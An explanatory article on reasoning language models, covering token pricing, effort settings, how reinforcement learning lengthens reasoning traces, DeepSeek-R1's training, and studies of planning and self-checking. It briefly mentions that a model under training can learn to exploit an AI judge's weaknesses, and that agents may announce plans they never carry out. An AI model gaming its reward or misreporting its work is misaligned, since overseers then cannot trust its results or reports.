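# Reasoning models that plan, execute and check their own work: what the extra tokens cost and what that means for deployment

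## Tokens, prices and models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It typically drafts a plan, carries out the steps, checks some of them and sometimes abandons an approach and starts again. The strongest commercial models in December 2026 work this way, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The method helps on many hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming. It also costs more, because the provider has to generate the reasoning text as well as the reply, and the customer pays for both. The reasoning is often several times as long as the reply.

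### Tokens and how providers price them

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Puter's developer tutorial *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so a 500-token answer has about 375 words. The rule is rough, and each company splits text differently, so the same paragraph can take more tokens in one model than in another.

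A model writes one token at a time. It runs a calculation over the user's question and everything it has written so far to determine the next token, adds that token to the end of the text, and repeats. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) counts the arithmetic for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with about 1.7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each new token uses every weight once and also draws on every earlier token. With 16,000 earlier tokens, a single new token takes 3.6 billion multiplications, and frontier models are far larger. The content of the token doesn't affect the count, so at the same point in the text, a token in "let me check that again" takes as much arithmetic as one in the final answer.

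Businesses mostly buy access through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model, and providers publish a list price per million tokens. There are usually three rates. Input tokens are everything the customer sends: the question, any instructions and documents, the earlier turns of a conversation. Cached input tokens are the part of that text which the model has recently read already. The provider has kept the results of the computation and reuses them, a practice known as prompt caching, and charges much less for it. Output tokens are everything the model writes. OpenAI computes a charge by applying the rate for each category and adding up the results:

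cost per request = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache and $40 per million output tokens. An output token costs five times as much as a new input token and 200 times as much as a cached one. The current flagship models of OpenAI and Google have the same five-to-one ratio between output and input prices. Output costs more partly because hardware can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

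### The trace and the visible answer

The reasoning trace is all the text a model writes while working out its response to one request. Its tokens are reasoning tokens, which Anthropic and Google call thinking tokens. The visible answer is the part of the output that the user receives as the reply. Recent models do not always finish reasoning before they start the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that some can write visible text, go back to reasoning, call a tool such as a search engine and reason again.

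Providers differ in how much of the trace they show, but they bill reasoning tokens as output. Anthropic's Claude app presents reasoning in a section that the user can expand. OpenAI withholds the trace from API customers, though they can look up how many reasoning tokens the model used. Those tokens still take up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can work with at once. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum to *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* describes the output price as "including thinking tokens".

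Customers therefore cannot tell from a question what the answer will cost. OpenAI warns developers that input length does not predict output length, and advises them to set limits that leave room for reasoning tokens as well as the visible answer. A limit that covers only the expected reply may cut the model off before the reply begins.

The maximum cost of a single request is also high. GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra replaced at the top of OpenAI's range, can write up to 128,000 output tokens per request, which costs $6.40 at the $50 per million listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Gemini 4 models can write a million tokens in one go, which costs $20 at the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, the model Google describes as its most capable for reasoning. Since November 13, 2026, under the terms in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, customers whose output passes 32,000 tokens have had to pay for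 the tokens that can be retrieved, even if the request fails because a connection timed out.

### From a prompting trick to the default

In 2022 researchers at Google found that a language model solved more multi-step problems when its prompt contained a few examples with the intermediate steps written out, because the model then wrote out its own steps. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (a method that rewards outputs judged to be good) to train o1, released as a preview in September 2024, to write out long reasoning without needing such a prompt. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the most interesting new feature was that customers were billed for reasoning tokens they could not see. OpenAI suggested allowing around 25,000 of these tokens for suitable prompts, and it raised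 the output limit from GPT-4o's 16,384 tokens to 32,768 for o1-preview and 65,536 for the smaller o1-mini. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 at lower cost, and published its weights for anyone to download. By late 2026 leading models normally reasoned before answering, and on several models customers can no longer switch this off.

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 thinks at every setting, and API requests to disable thinking or manually set the number of thinking tokens return an error. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also have no "none" option for reasoning, but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do.

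### The effort setting

What customers control instead is effort. The effort setting is an option in each request that tells the model how much to reason; Anthropic describes it as a control over how many tokens Claude spends on a response. Anthropic sells five levels, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes each of them:

- **low** keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks;
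- **medium** gives moderate thinking, and may also skip it for simple queries;
- **high**, the default, means that the model almost always thinks, and deeply on complex tasks;
- **xhigh** means that it always thinks deeply, with extended exploration;
- **max** removes any constraint on depth.

So "always on" mainly means that a user of Fable 5.2 can ask for less reasoning but cannot turn it off. It does not necessarily mean that the model reasons before every reply.

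OpenAI uses the same five names for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and adds "none" on the models that allow it. Its default for GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra is medium, one step below Anthropic's, so customers of the two companies who leave the setting unchanged do not get comparable amounts of reasoning. Even at the same level, the number of tokens varies with the model and the problem, because the level only tells the model how thorough to be. Developers can set the level for each request. OpenAI's sample code for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, sets effort to low for a short scripting task.

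In a small test by Willison (2026), the same request to GPT-6.2 Astra cost almost eight times as much at max effort as at high. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* gives the cost on Astra as 11.55 cents at high, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. The prompt is very short, so nearly all of the cost is for output, and at $40 per million tokens the totals correspond to roughly 2,900, 4,400 and 22,000 tokens. The max drawing was more detailed, so some of the increase went into the picture itself, and a single drawing per setting is weak evidence about averages. GPT-6.2 Sol, whose list price per token is a quarter of Astra's, cost 13.69 cents at max, more than Astra at high.

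### The bill for one answer

Take a question to Claude Fable 5.2 whose answer runs to 500 tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, the answer costs $0.02. Now suppose that the model first writes 5,000 reasoning tokens. The output is 5,500 tokens and costs $0.22. The token multiplier, which is the number of tokens generated with reasoning divided by the number generated without it, is 11, and the output bill has grown by the same factor. The user may see no difference at all in the length of the reply. A business that handles a million such questions pays $220,000 for output where it would have paid $20,000. (On Fable 5.2 the cheaper case is one that the customer can encourage, by choosing low effort, but cannot guarantee.)

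Reasoning makes up a smaller share of the cost when the input is long. If the question comes with a 50,000-token document that the model has not read before, the document alone costs $0.40, and the request costs $0.42 without reasoning and $0.62 with it. Reasoning then adds less than half to the cost. Once the document is in the cache, reading it costs one cent, and the totals fall to $0.03 and $0.23. Reasoning tokens therefore account for most of the cost when the input is cached, even in long requests.

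The same token counts give the following output bills at other providers. The early December 2026 prices come from the sources already named for Anthropic and Google, and from OpenAI's *Flagship models* for the GPT-6.2 family.

| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | 500-token answer | Same answer after 5,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $0.020 | $0.220 |
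| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $0.020 | $0.220 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.010 | $0.110 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $0.0075 | $0.0825 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.005 | $0.055 |

These prices are recent. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost a fifth less than their predecessors, which both sold at $10 for input and $50 for output. But Gemini 4 Carbon doubled in price on December 1, when its promotional price of $2 for input and $10 for output ended.

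Providers charge more for faster output, which matters for reasoning models because a user may have to wait for the whole trace before the answer starts. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price, which raises the cost of the $0.22 answer to $0.44. OpenAI's Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March, or $0.66 and then $1.32 for the same 5,500 tokens. For customers who can wait, Google halves the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on requests that it may process in batches.

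The table holds token counts fixed, but real models use different numbers of tokens for the same problem. One model may need 2,000 reasoning tokens where another uses 20,000, so a model with a higher list price can be cheaper per task. In the example, the customer pays an extra $0.20 per request, for text they may never see, in the hope of a better answer. That is very little money for a tax calculation or a fault in a payment system. For a shop's chatbot that gives out opening hours a million times a year, it adds up to $200,000 for answers that would have been correct anyway. Most uses lie somewhere between these, where it is harder to decide whether the $0.22 answer is worth buying over the $0.02 one.

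## How models learn to plan, work through and check

Reasoning traces are long mainly because of how developers train the models. A language model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of web pages and books. Many of these contain maths and program code, so the model can already produce something like a worked solution, though often a wrong one. Developers then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The program checks only the result, so the model can use any method that works.

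### Learning from answers that a program can check

Training repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem.
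4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

In the terms of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the next step given everything written so far. Training makes whole sequences of steps more likely if they ended in success. DeepSeek used a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which measures each attempt against the others in its group:

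advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't push the model in either direction. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, so a single lucky attempt changes little.

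The algorithm does not identify which sentences in a successful attempt helped, so it makes the whole attempt more likely. If attempts that contain "let me check that" succeed more often than attempts that don't, the phrase and the checking that follows it become more common over thousands of problems. Setting out a plan, testing a simple case and abandoning an approach that leads nowhere can become more common in the same way, without developers having to ask for them.

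Some arithmetic shows how strong the incentive can be. Take a type of problem that the model solves 40% of the time in one pass of 2,000 tokens. If it could tell when a pass had failed, and then tried again with the same chance of success, it would solve 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.4) = 64% of them. The average attempt would grow to 3,200 tokens. The training score rises from 0.40 to 0.64, and the extra 1,200 tokens do not enter into the calculation at all. (Real models are less reliable at spotting their own failures, so the real gain is smaller.)

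A correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 20,000 unless the developer adds a penalty for length. Every attempt has a maximum length, which is the only limit that always applies. If the model reaches it before giving an answer, it gets no reward.

Under these conditions traces usually get longer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of models trained with reinforcement learning. In the training runs analysed in *Re²* (2026), traces grew steadily under a standard method because they contained more reflection, error correction and changes of strategy. But in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the responses of two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, became shorter during training, possibly because shorter responses are more likely to finish within the token budget. In one set of experiments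 in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), on subjects where a program could not verify the answers, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered. The researchers could not fully explain this. Trace length depends on the reward, and rewarding verifiable answers to hard problems tends to increase it.

Responses also grow longer on problems that do not need it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly every time. By the formula above, these questions have an advantage of zero, so they contribute nothing to the model's updates. The model's responses to them still grew longer, on both training questions and unseen test questions. This is probably because the model uses the same weights for all problems, so a habit of double-checking learned on hard questions also appears on easy ones. Customers therefore pay for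 some checking that easy questions do not need.

### DeepSeek-R1 as the public example

OpenAI did not publish o1's training recipe or reasoning traces, so most public knowledge of the method comes from DeepSeek's R1. That model dates from January 2025 and is now outdated, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training in detail, beginning with an experimental version called R1-Zero.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The researchers deliberately skipped the usual intermediate step, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, since people's written solutions often omit the checking. A short instruction told the model to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own marked section. At every training step, the model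 made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. It was rewarded equally for a correct answer and for the required format, with no reward for good reasoning itself and no penalty for length. DeepSeek also avoided using another AI model as the judge on these problems, because a model under training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for high-school students, R1-Zero went from 15.6% of answers correct to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. As its accuracy rose, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. On a standard set of maths problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easiest three levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

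After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Accuracy and average length both jumped at that point. Some attempts had evidently been running out of space under the old limit, but the size of the effect is uncertain because DeepSeek did not run a parallel version without the change.

DeepSeek's researchers also tracked how often the model used ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one algebra problem, the model stopped partway through, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and went back over its steps. The researchers treated this as evidence that self-checking had emerged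 from the reward alone, since nobody had taught it directly.

Reinforcement learning made written self-correction much more frequent in R1-Zero but probably did not create it, because the base model's training text probably already included examples. DeepSeek says that text contained a good deal of maths and code, and that some web pages held answers generated by OpenAI's models. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models. The DeepSeek team responded to its reviewers by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

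R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released R1 in stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 examples for a fresh copy of the base model to imitate. Roughly three quarters of these were reasoning problems, and the maths examples averaged about 6,100 tokens each. A second round of reinforcement learning followed. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly higher than R1-Zero. Unlike R1-Zero, however, it learned long traces partly by copying them. DeepSeek had also asked for a conversational tone in the examples, so the "hmm" and "okay" in R1's traces are partly a matter of style. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 still reasoned too much on simple questions.

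### What later open models changed

R1 had little control over the length of its own reasoning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, put token budgets into the prompt and found that the model often went far past them. Developers of more recent open models have dealt with this during training, by putting a price on tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, which amounts to:

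reward = score for correctness − (charge per token × tokens written)

The shorter of two correct answers now gets a higher reward. The model also receives the requested effort level as part of its input, and training at different levels teaches it to match the length of its answers to the request. DeepSeek's later models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), can also answer without reasoning or with several levels of reasoning effort. Commercial models with effort settings may be trained in a similar way to Beam.

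Penalizing long responses need not reduce accuracy. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small open model trained with a length budget for each problem and a weaker length penalty on difficult ones. Over two stages of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on a set of programming problems rose from 65.5% to 72.1%, while its average response fell from about 25,900 tokens to 15,200. Long traces are therefore partly a result of R1's reward, which later developers could change.

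### The parts of a trace

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces by hand to find recurring steps. They then had GPT-4o label the steps in 400 traces from four kinds of task, and inspected the labels. In nearly every trace, R1 restated the problem, broke it into parts and worked through to a first answer, reconsidered that answer one or more times, and then settled on a result.

For example, suppose a courier cycles 12 km to a depot at 12 km/h and returns by the same road at 24 km/h. Asked for the average speed over the whole trip, a model might write the following before replying "16 km/h".

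| Part of the trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Restating the problem | I need one average speed for the whole trip, there and back. |
| First decomposition | There are two speeds, 12 and 24. The number halfway between them is 18, so the average is 18 km/h. |
| Reconsideration | Wait, the courier spends longer on the slow leg, so the speeds shouldn't count equally. I'll find the time for each leg, then divide the total distance by the total time. Out: 12 ÷ 12 = 1 hour. Back: 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5 hours. That makes 24 km in 1.5 hours, which is 16 km/h. |
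| Another reconsideration | Let me check that another way. At 16 km/h, 24 km takes 1.5 hours, and the two legs also add up to 1.5 hours. So 16 holds. |
| Final answer | I'm confident now. The average speed is 16 km/h. |

The trace has about 120 words for a two-word reply, and more than a quarter of them come after the model has reached the right answer. The "wait" is worth the extra tokens because it leads the model to correct a wrong answer. The check that follows isn't worth them, because it reuses the same two travel times and so could not have caught a mistake in them.

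In training, an attempt that stopped at 18 km/h would score 0 and this one would score 1. The update then makes the whole trace more likely, including the check that changed nothing. Over many problems, a check that never helped would not become more likely on average, but it would become less likely only if training penalized length.

R1's real traces contain a lot of this, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In one example, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. R1 quickly gets the correct answer, three, and then rechecks several times what "half that much" refers to. In a longer example, the question is how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 finds the correct answer, 720, early on, then gets 240 with another method and goes back and forth between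 them. By the twentieth round it has reached 480.

The first decomposition is usually the longest single part. Later rounds tend to be shorter, with an occasional long one when the model tries a new approach. Restating the problem and settling on an answer take about the same number of tokens whatever the task. Most of the difference in length between tasks comes from the reconsidering in between, which makes the cost of a request hard to predict. R1's statements of confidence don't help much with this, because it often re-examined something it had just expressed confidence in.

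### Three things called planning

People use the word "planning" for three different things that reasoning models do, and they cost different amounts and fail in different ways.

A **written plan** is a statement in the trace that describes what the model is going to do. In the courier example, the plan is "I'll find the time for each leg, then divide the total distance by the total time." It takes only a few tokens.

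An **implied plan** exists only in the order of the steps. The first attempt at the courier problem averages the two speeds without stating a method, though a reader can infer it. R1 mostly works like this. Marjanović and colleagues found that it plans while it carries out the steps, whereas people often plan a difficult problem before they start. An implied plan adds no tokens of its own, but if the approach is wrong, the model may not detect this until it has done all the work.

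A **handed-over plan** is a set of instructions for someone or something else to carry out. A model may list steps for a program that runs tools, or for other AI agents. Developers also write plans for agents, usually in the standing instructions that an agent receives with every task. The agent reads the plan as input, then decides for itself what to do at each step.

#### Does a written plan steer what follows?

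A model could write a plan and then ignore it. The most direct evidence that plans matter comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which tested individual sentences in the traces of a 14-billion-weight model trained on R1's output. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues had the model finish a trace 100 times from just before a given sentence and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the final answers, leaving out cases where the model had written a similar sentence again. A large difference in the answers meant that the sentence mattered.

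Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back, changed the final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations looked most important when the researchers used a cruder method, which cut the model off at each sentence and forced it to answer at once. They explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined by an earlier decision. In the courier problem, once the model has decided to find the time for each leg, it will almost certainly compute 12 ÷ 24.

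Two other tests supported this finding. Certain components of the model direct its attention back to particular earlier sentences, mostly ones where it planned, expressed doubt or checked its work. Switching off those components reduced accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen ones. The researchers also blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how its later text changed. The results agreed only weakly with those of the first method, with an average correlation of 0.20.

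The experiment covered 20 traces on 10 maths problems, chosen because the model solved them between a quarter and three quarters of the time. A change of approach is most likely to change the answer on such problems. The results are good evidence that a written plan can steer a trace, but weak evidence about how often it does so in ordinary use or in much larger models.

#### Do agents follow plans they are given?

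There is more evidence on plans given to an agent. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix faults in real software. The standard plan told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, change the code and check the repair. The study scored each run on how many of these stages it included, whether they came in the right order and whether the agent added others. An agent that found the code, changed it and submitted the result without testing covered half of the plan.

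How closely agents followed the plan varied, and those running on R1 followed it least. Agents fixed more faults with the plan than without it. Runs that kept to the plan succeeded more often, though this may be partly because easier faults are easier to fix by following the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps also helped, perhaps because models lose track of a plan given at the start of a long run as error messages and file contents pile up. But agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, and even sensible additions could hurt if they did not fit the model's usual way of working.

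The four models in that study are now old (the newest is GPT-5 mini), and current models may follow instructions better. But an agent that announces a plan may not carry it out, so the scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives credit for a step only if the agent's actions or their results show that it was completed, not if the reasoning text merely mentions it.

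### Why some traces are longer than others

Harder problems produce longer traces. In DeepSeek's tests on maths competition problems from 2024, R1 used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For "1 + 1" it used fewer than 100. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic and OpenAI now charge for their top models, 7,000 tokens cost 28 cents and 18,000 cost 72 cents.

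Hard problems take more tokens partly because they have more steps and partly because they need more attempts. A model that stops when it succeeds needs 1.1 passes on average if each pass succeeds 90% of the time, and five if each succeeds 20% of the time. Training reinforces this difference because a second attempt gains little on easy problems. In its study of always-solved questions, *Anti-Length Shift* found that reflective words and response length grew on both easy and hard problems, but more on the hard ones.

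Failed attempts raise the average length further. In the *Re²* experiments, wrong traces were noticeably longer than correct ones because the model kept trying to repair a flawed beginning. Marjanović and colleagues also found more word-for-word repetition as maths problems got harder, so some of the added length is repeated reasoning.

Longer responses do not always mean harder questions, however. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to answer 100 factual questions, each with a short passage of text. For the same questions, the average response was about 200 tokens when the passage contained the right answer and about 1,300 when it was irrelevant. A person would probably have seen at a glance that the irrelevant passages were useless. Businesses that feed search results or documents to a model may be paying for extra reasoning whenever the material is irrelevant.

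The length of the reasoning also varies greatly between models on the same problem. Marjanović and colleagues gave two open models from 2025 a maths problem that required putting three numbers into a formula and adding the results. Alibaba's Qwen3 worked out the answer, 14/3, and then went over the calculation several more times. OpenAI's gpt-oss set out the calculation once and stopped, and both models were right. Across a larger set of problems, Qwen3's traces were even longer than R1's, while gpt-oss's mostly lacked the repeated reconsidering.

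Training is an obvious candidate for the cause, though the comparison does not isolate one. Developers choose whether to penalize length, how long an attempt may run and what style of reasoning the model sees as examples. The model's capability matters too. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) tested models on questions about images of physical spaces. The largest version of Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion weights, wrote shorter traces and answered more accurately than the version with 8 billion, whose traces were wordy but shallow. A small model may have a much lower price per token, but longer traces can offset some of the saving.

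## Whether the model's checks catch its mistakes

Customers pay for every check in a reasoning trace, even if it confirms an answer that was already right or misses a mistake. The mistakes a check can catch depend mainly on what the model compares its work with.

### What a model can check against

A model can check its work within its reasoning trace by rereading a step, redoing it or trying another method. It can also run an outside test, such as executing the code it has just written. A developer can add a separate check by using a fresh attempt, a different model or a vote among several attempts.

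A model can recheck its work on any question without tools, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the check, and the first attempt is still in the context window when the model writes the check. Redoing a sum has a good chance of exposing an arithmetic slip, which may not happen twice, but a false belief will affect every recheck. For example, a model that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will say that two days separate February 28 and March 1 in the year 2100. When it checks, it divides 2100 by 4, gets exactly 525 and confirms the answer. The division is correct, but century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the real gap is one day. If half of a model's errors on some task are slips and half come from false beliefs, redoing the work will catch at most about half of them, however often the model does it.

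A calendar program gives the same answer whatever the model believes about leap years. Other outside tests include running code, looking up a figure in a database, and submitting a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The model still chooses what to test. If a customer wants a list sorted from newest to oldest and the model thinks they want the opposite, it will probably write tests for the wrong order, and its code will pass them. A proof checker has the same limit, because it doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one the user had in mind. Tests also add tokens, since the model has to read the results.

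A second opinion from the same model isn't anchored to the first attempt, but it can repeat mistakes that come from what the model learned. Another model may make different mistakes, though many models learn from much the same text. A majority vote favours the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and makes three independent attempts, which use three times the tokens, at least two will be right 78.4% of the time. If it gets the question right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority will be right 35.2% of the time.

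### When a check raises accuracy

Catching mistakes is only half of what a check has to do. It also has to leave right answers alone. A simple model with five rates shows how the two combine:

- **p** is the share of questions the model gets right on the first try.
- **d** is the share of wrong answers that the check detects.
- **r** is the share of detected errors that the model then repairs.
- **f** is the share of right answers that the check flags by mistake.
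- **b** is the share of those flagged right answers that the model goes on to spoil.

accuracy after checking = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr

The first term is the right answers that stay right after the check, and the second is the wrong answers that the check corrects. The results below are for 1,000 questions at two levels of first-try accuracy, with d = 0.5, r = 0.6, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of a particular model.

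| | First-try accuracy 80% | First-try accuracy 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first try | 800 | 970 |
| Right answers the check flags | 80 | 97 |
| Right answers the model spoils | 24 | 29 |
| Wrong on the first try | 200 | 30 |
| Wrong answers the check detects | 100 | 15 |
| Wrong answers the model repairs | 60 | 9 |
| Right after checking | 836 | 950 |

The same check raises accuracy from 80% to 83.6% but lowers it from 97% to about 95%. At 97%, so few errors are left to repair that the losses from false alarms exceed the gains from repairs. The gains and losses balance at a starting accuracy of p = dr ÷ (dr + fb) = 0.30 ÷ 0.33, or about 91%.

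The break-even point depends heavily on the rates. If the check flags only 2% of right answers instead of 10%, break-even rises to 98%. With the same r and b, an outside test that detected 90% of errors and flagged 1% of right answers would raise the 80% model to 90.6% and the 97% model to 98.3%.

Each repeat of the check helps less than the last. Starting from 80% accuracy, successive rounds at the illustrative rates give 83.6%, 86.0% and 87.6%, approaching a limit of 91%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the errors that survive a first recheck are disproportionately ones the model cannot detect.

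### Self-correction before reasoning models

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review their own answers and revise them if necessary. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, so it must have abandoned at least 4% of its right answers. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their experimenters had used the correct answers, which nobody has in real use, to decide when the model should stop revising. This sets f to zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall.

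GPT-4 was not trained with the reinforcement learning that makes today's models check their work unprompted, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It explains why researchers later wanted to know whether models that had learned to check their work unprompted had also become better at it.

### How often a recheck changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked each place where a trace reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample of 100 traces. The researchers treated everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

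More than 90% of the models' reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The share of corrections is low partly because many first answers were already right. A fairer measure is how often a wrong answer becomes right at the next attempt within the trace. Kang and colleagues found that this happened between 4% and 6% of the time in two smaller models they had trained on reasoning traces. This rate corresponds to d × r for a single recheck, which was 30% in the illustration above. They also tried to teach self-correction directly by varying the share of training traces that contained a genuine correction from none to all, but the rate of successful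 corrections did not improve.

Training on examples with more rechecking raised scores, almost entirely by improving the models' first answers. The researchers cut the training traces off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest, but the 5,636 extra tokens of reflection they wrote per response contributed only 0.3 points. First answers also accounted for almost all the improvement in two other models that had gone through reinforcement learning. Traces full of rechecking may show a model more ways to approach a problem, which would help it get the answer right the first time.

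#### What the rechecks are still worth

The same experiments contain evidence that rechecking helps. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached an answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the five sets for this model, it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. On the easiest set, it fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so rechecking had been cutting errors by more than half. The illustrative rates predict that rechecking makes a very accurate model less accurate, but there was no sign of that on the easiest set, which suggests that Qwen3-8B rarely abandons a right answer on such problems. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the program stopping the model before it had really reached an answer.

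Rechecking used about 4,500 extra tokens per problem and produced 3.8 more right answers per hundred problems. That is roughly 119,000 tokens for each additional right answer, compared with about 13,000 per right answer on the first pass. Whether rechecking is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs the customer.

Counting only what follows the first answer also leaves out any checking done before it. If a model fixes a sign error halfway through a derivation, before reaching any result, the method records a correct first answer and no correction. Some of the sentences of doubt that changed the final answers in Bogdan and colleagues' tests probably came before the first answer. The low correction rates therefore apply to rechecking a finished answer, and they probably understate self-correction as a whole.

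### Blocking the word "wait"

Another way to measure the value of checking is to prevent it. A language model scores every possible token before choosing one, so a program can block a word by making its score very low. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) blocked "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay" in a model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to reason by imitating R1's traces. Across six sets of maths problems, its responses became 30.6% shorter and its average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 44.0% compared with 43.9% without blocking.

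Average accuracy was stable, but accuracy rose on two of the six sets and fell on four, including both years of the AIME, where it went from about 21% to about 19%. The researchers capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the normal AIME responses averaged more than 7,200, so many must have been cut off. With the words blocked, the share of failures that the researchers attributed to excessive reflection or a truncated response fell from 86% to 37%. Accuracy therefore stayed stable partly because the model finished answers that it would otherwise have left incomplete. With a higher limit, the result might have been less favourable.

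Ding and colleagues also showed how a model can get stuck. When they inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had contained none, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Wrong responses contained twice as many of the blocked words as right ones. That doesn't prove the words cause errors, since a model may also try again more often when it is failing on a hard problem.

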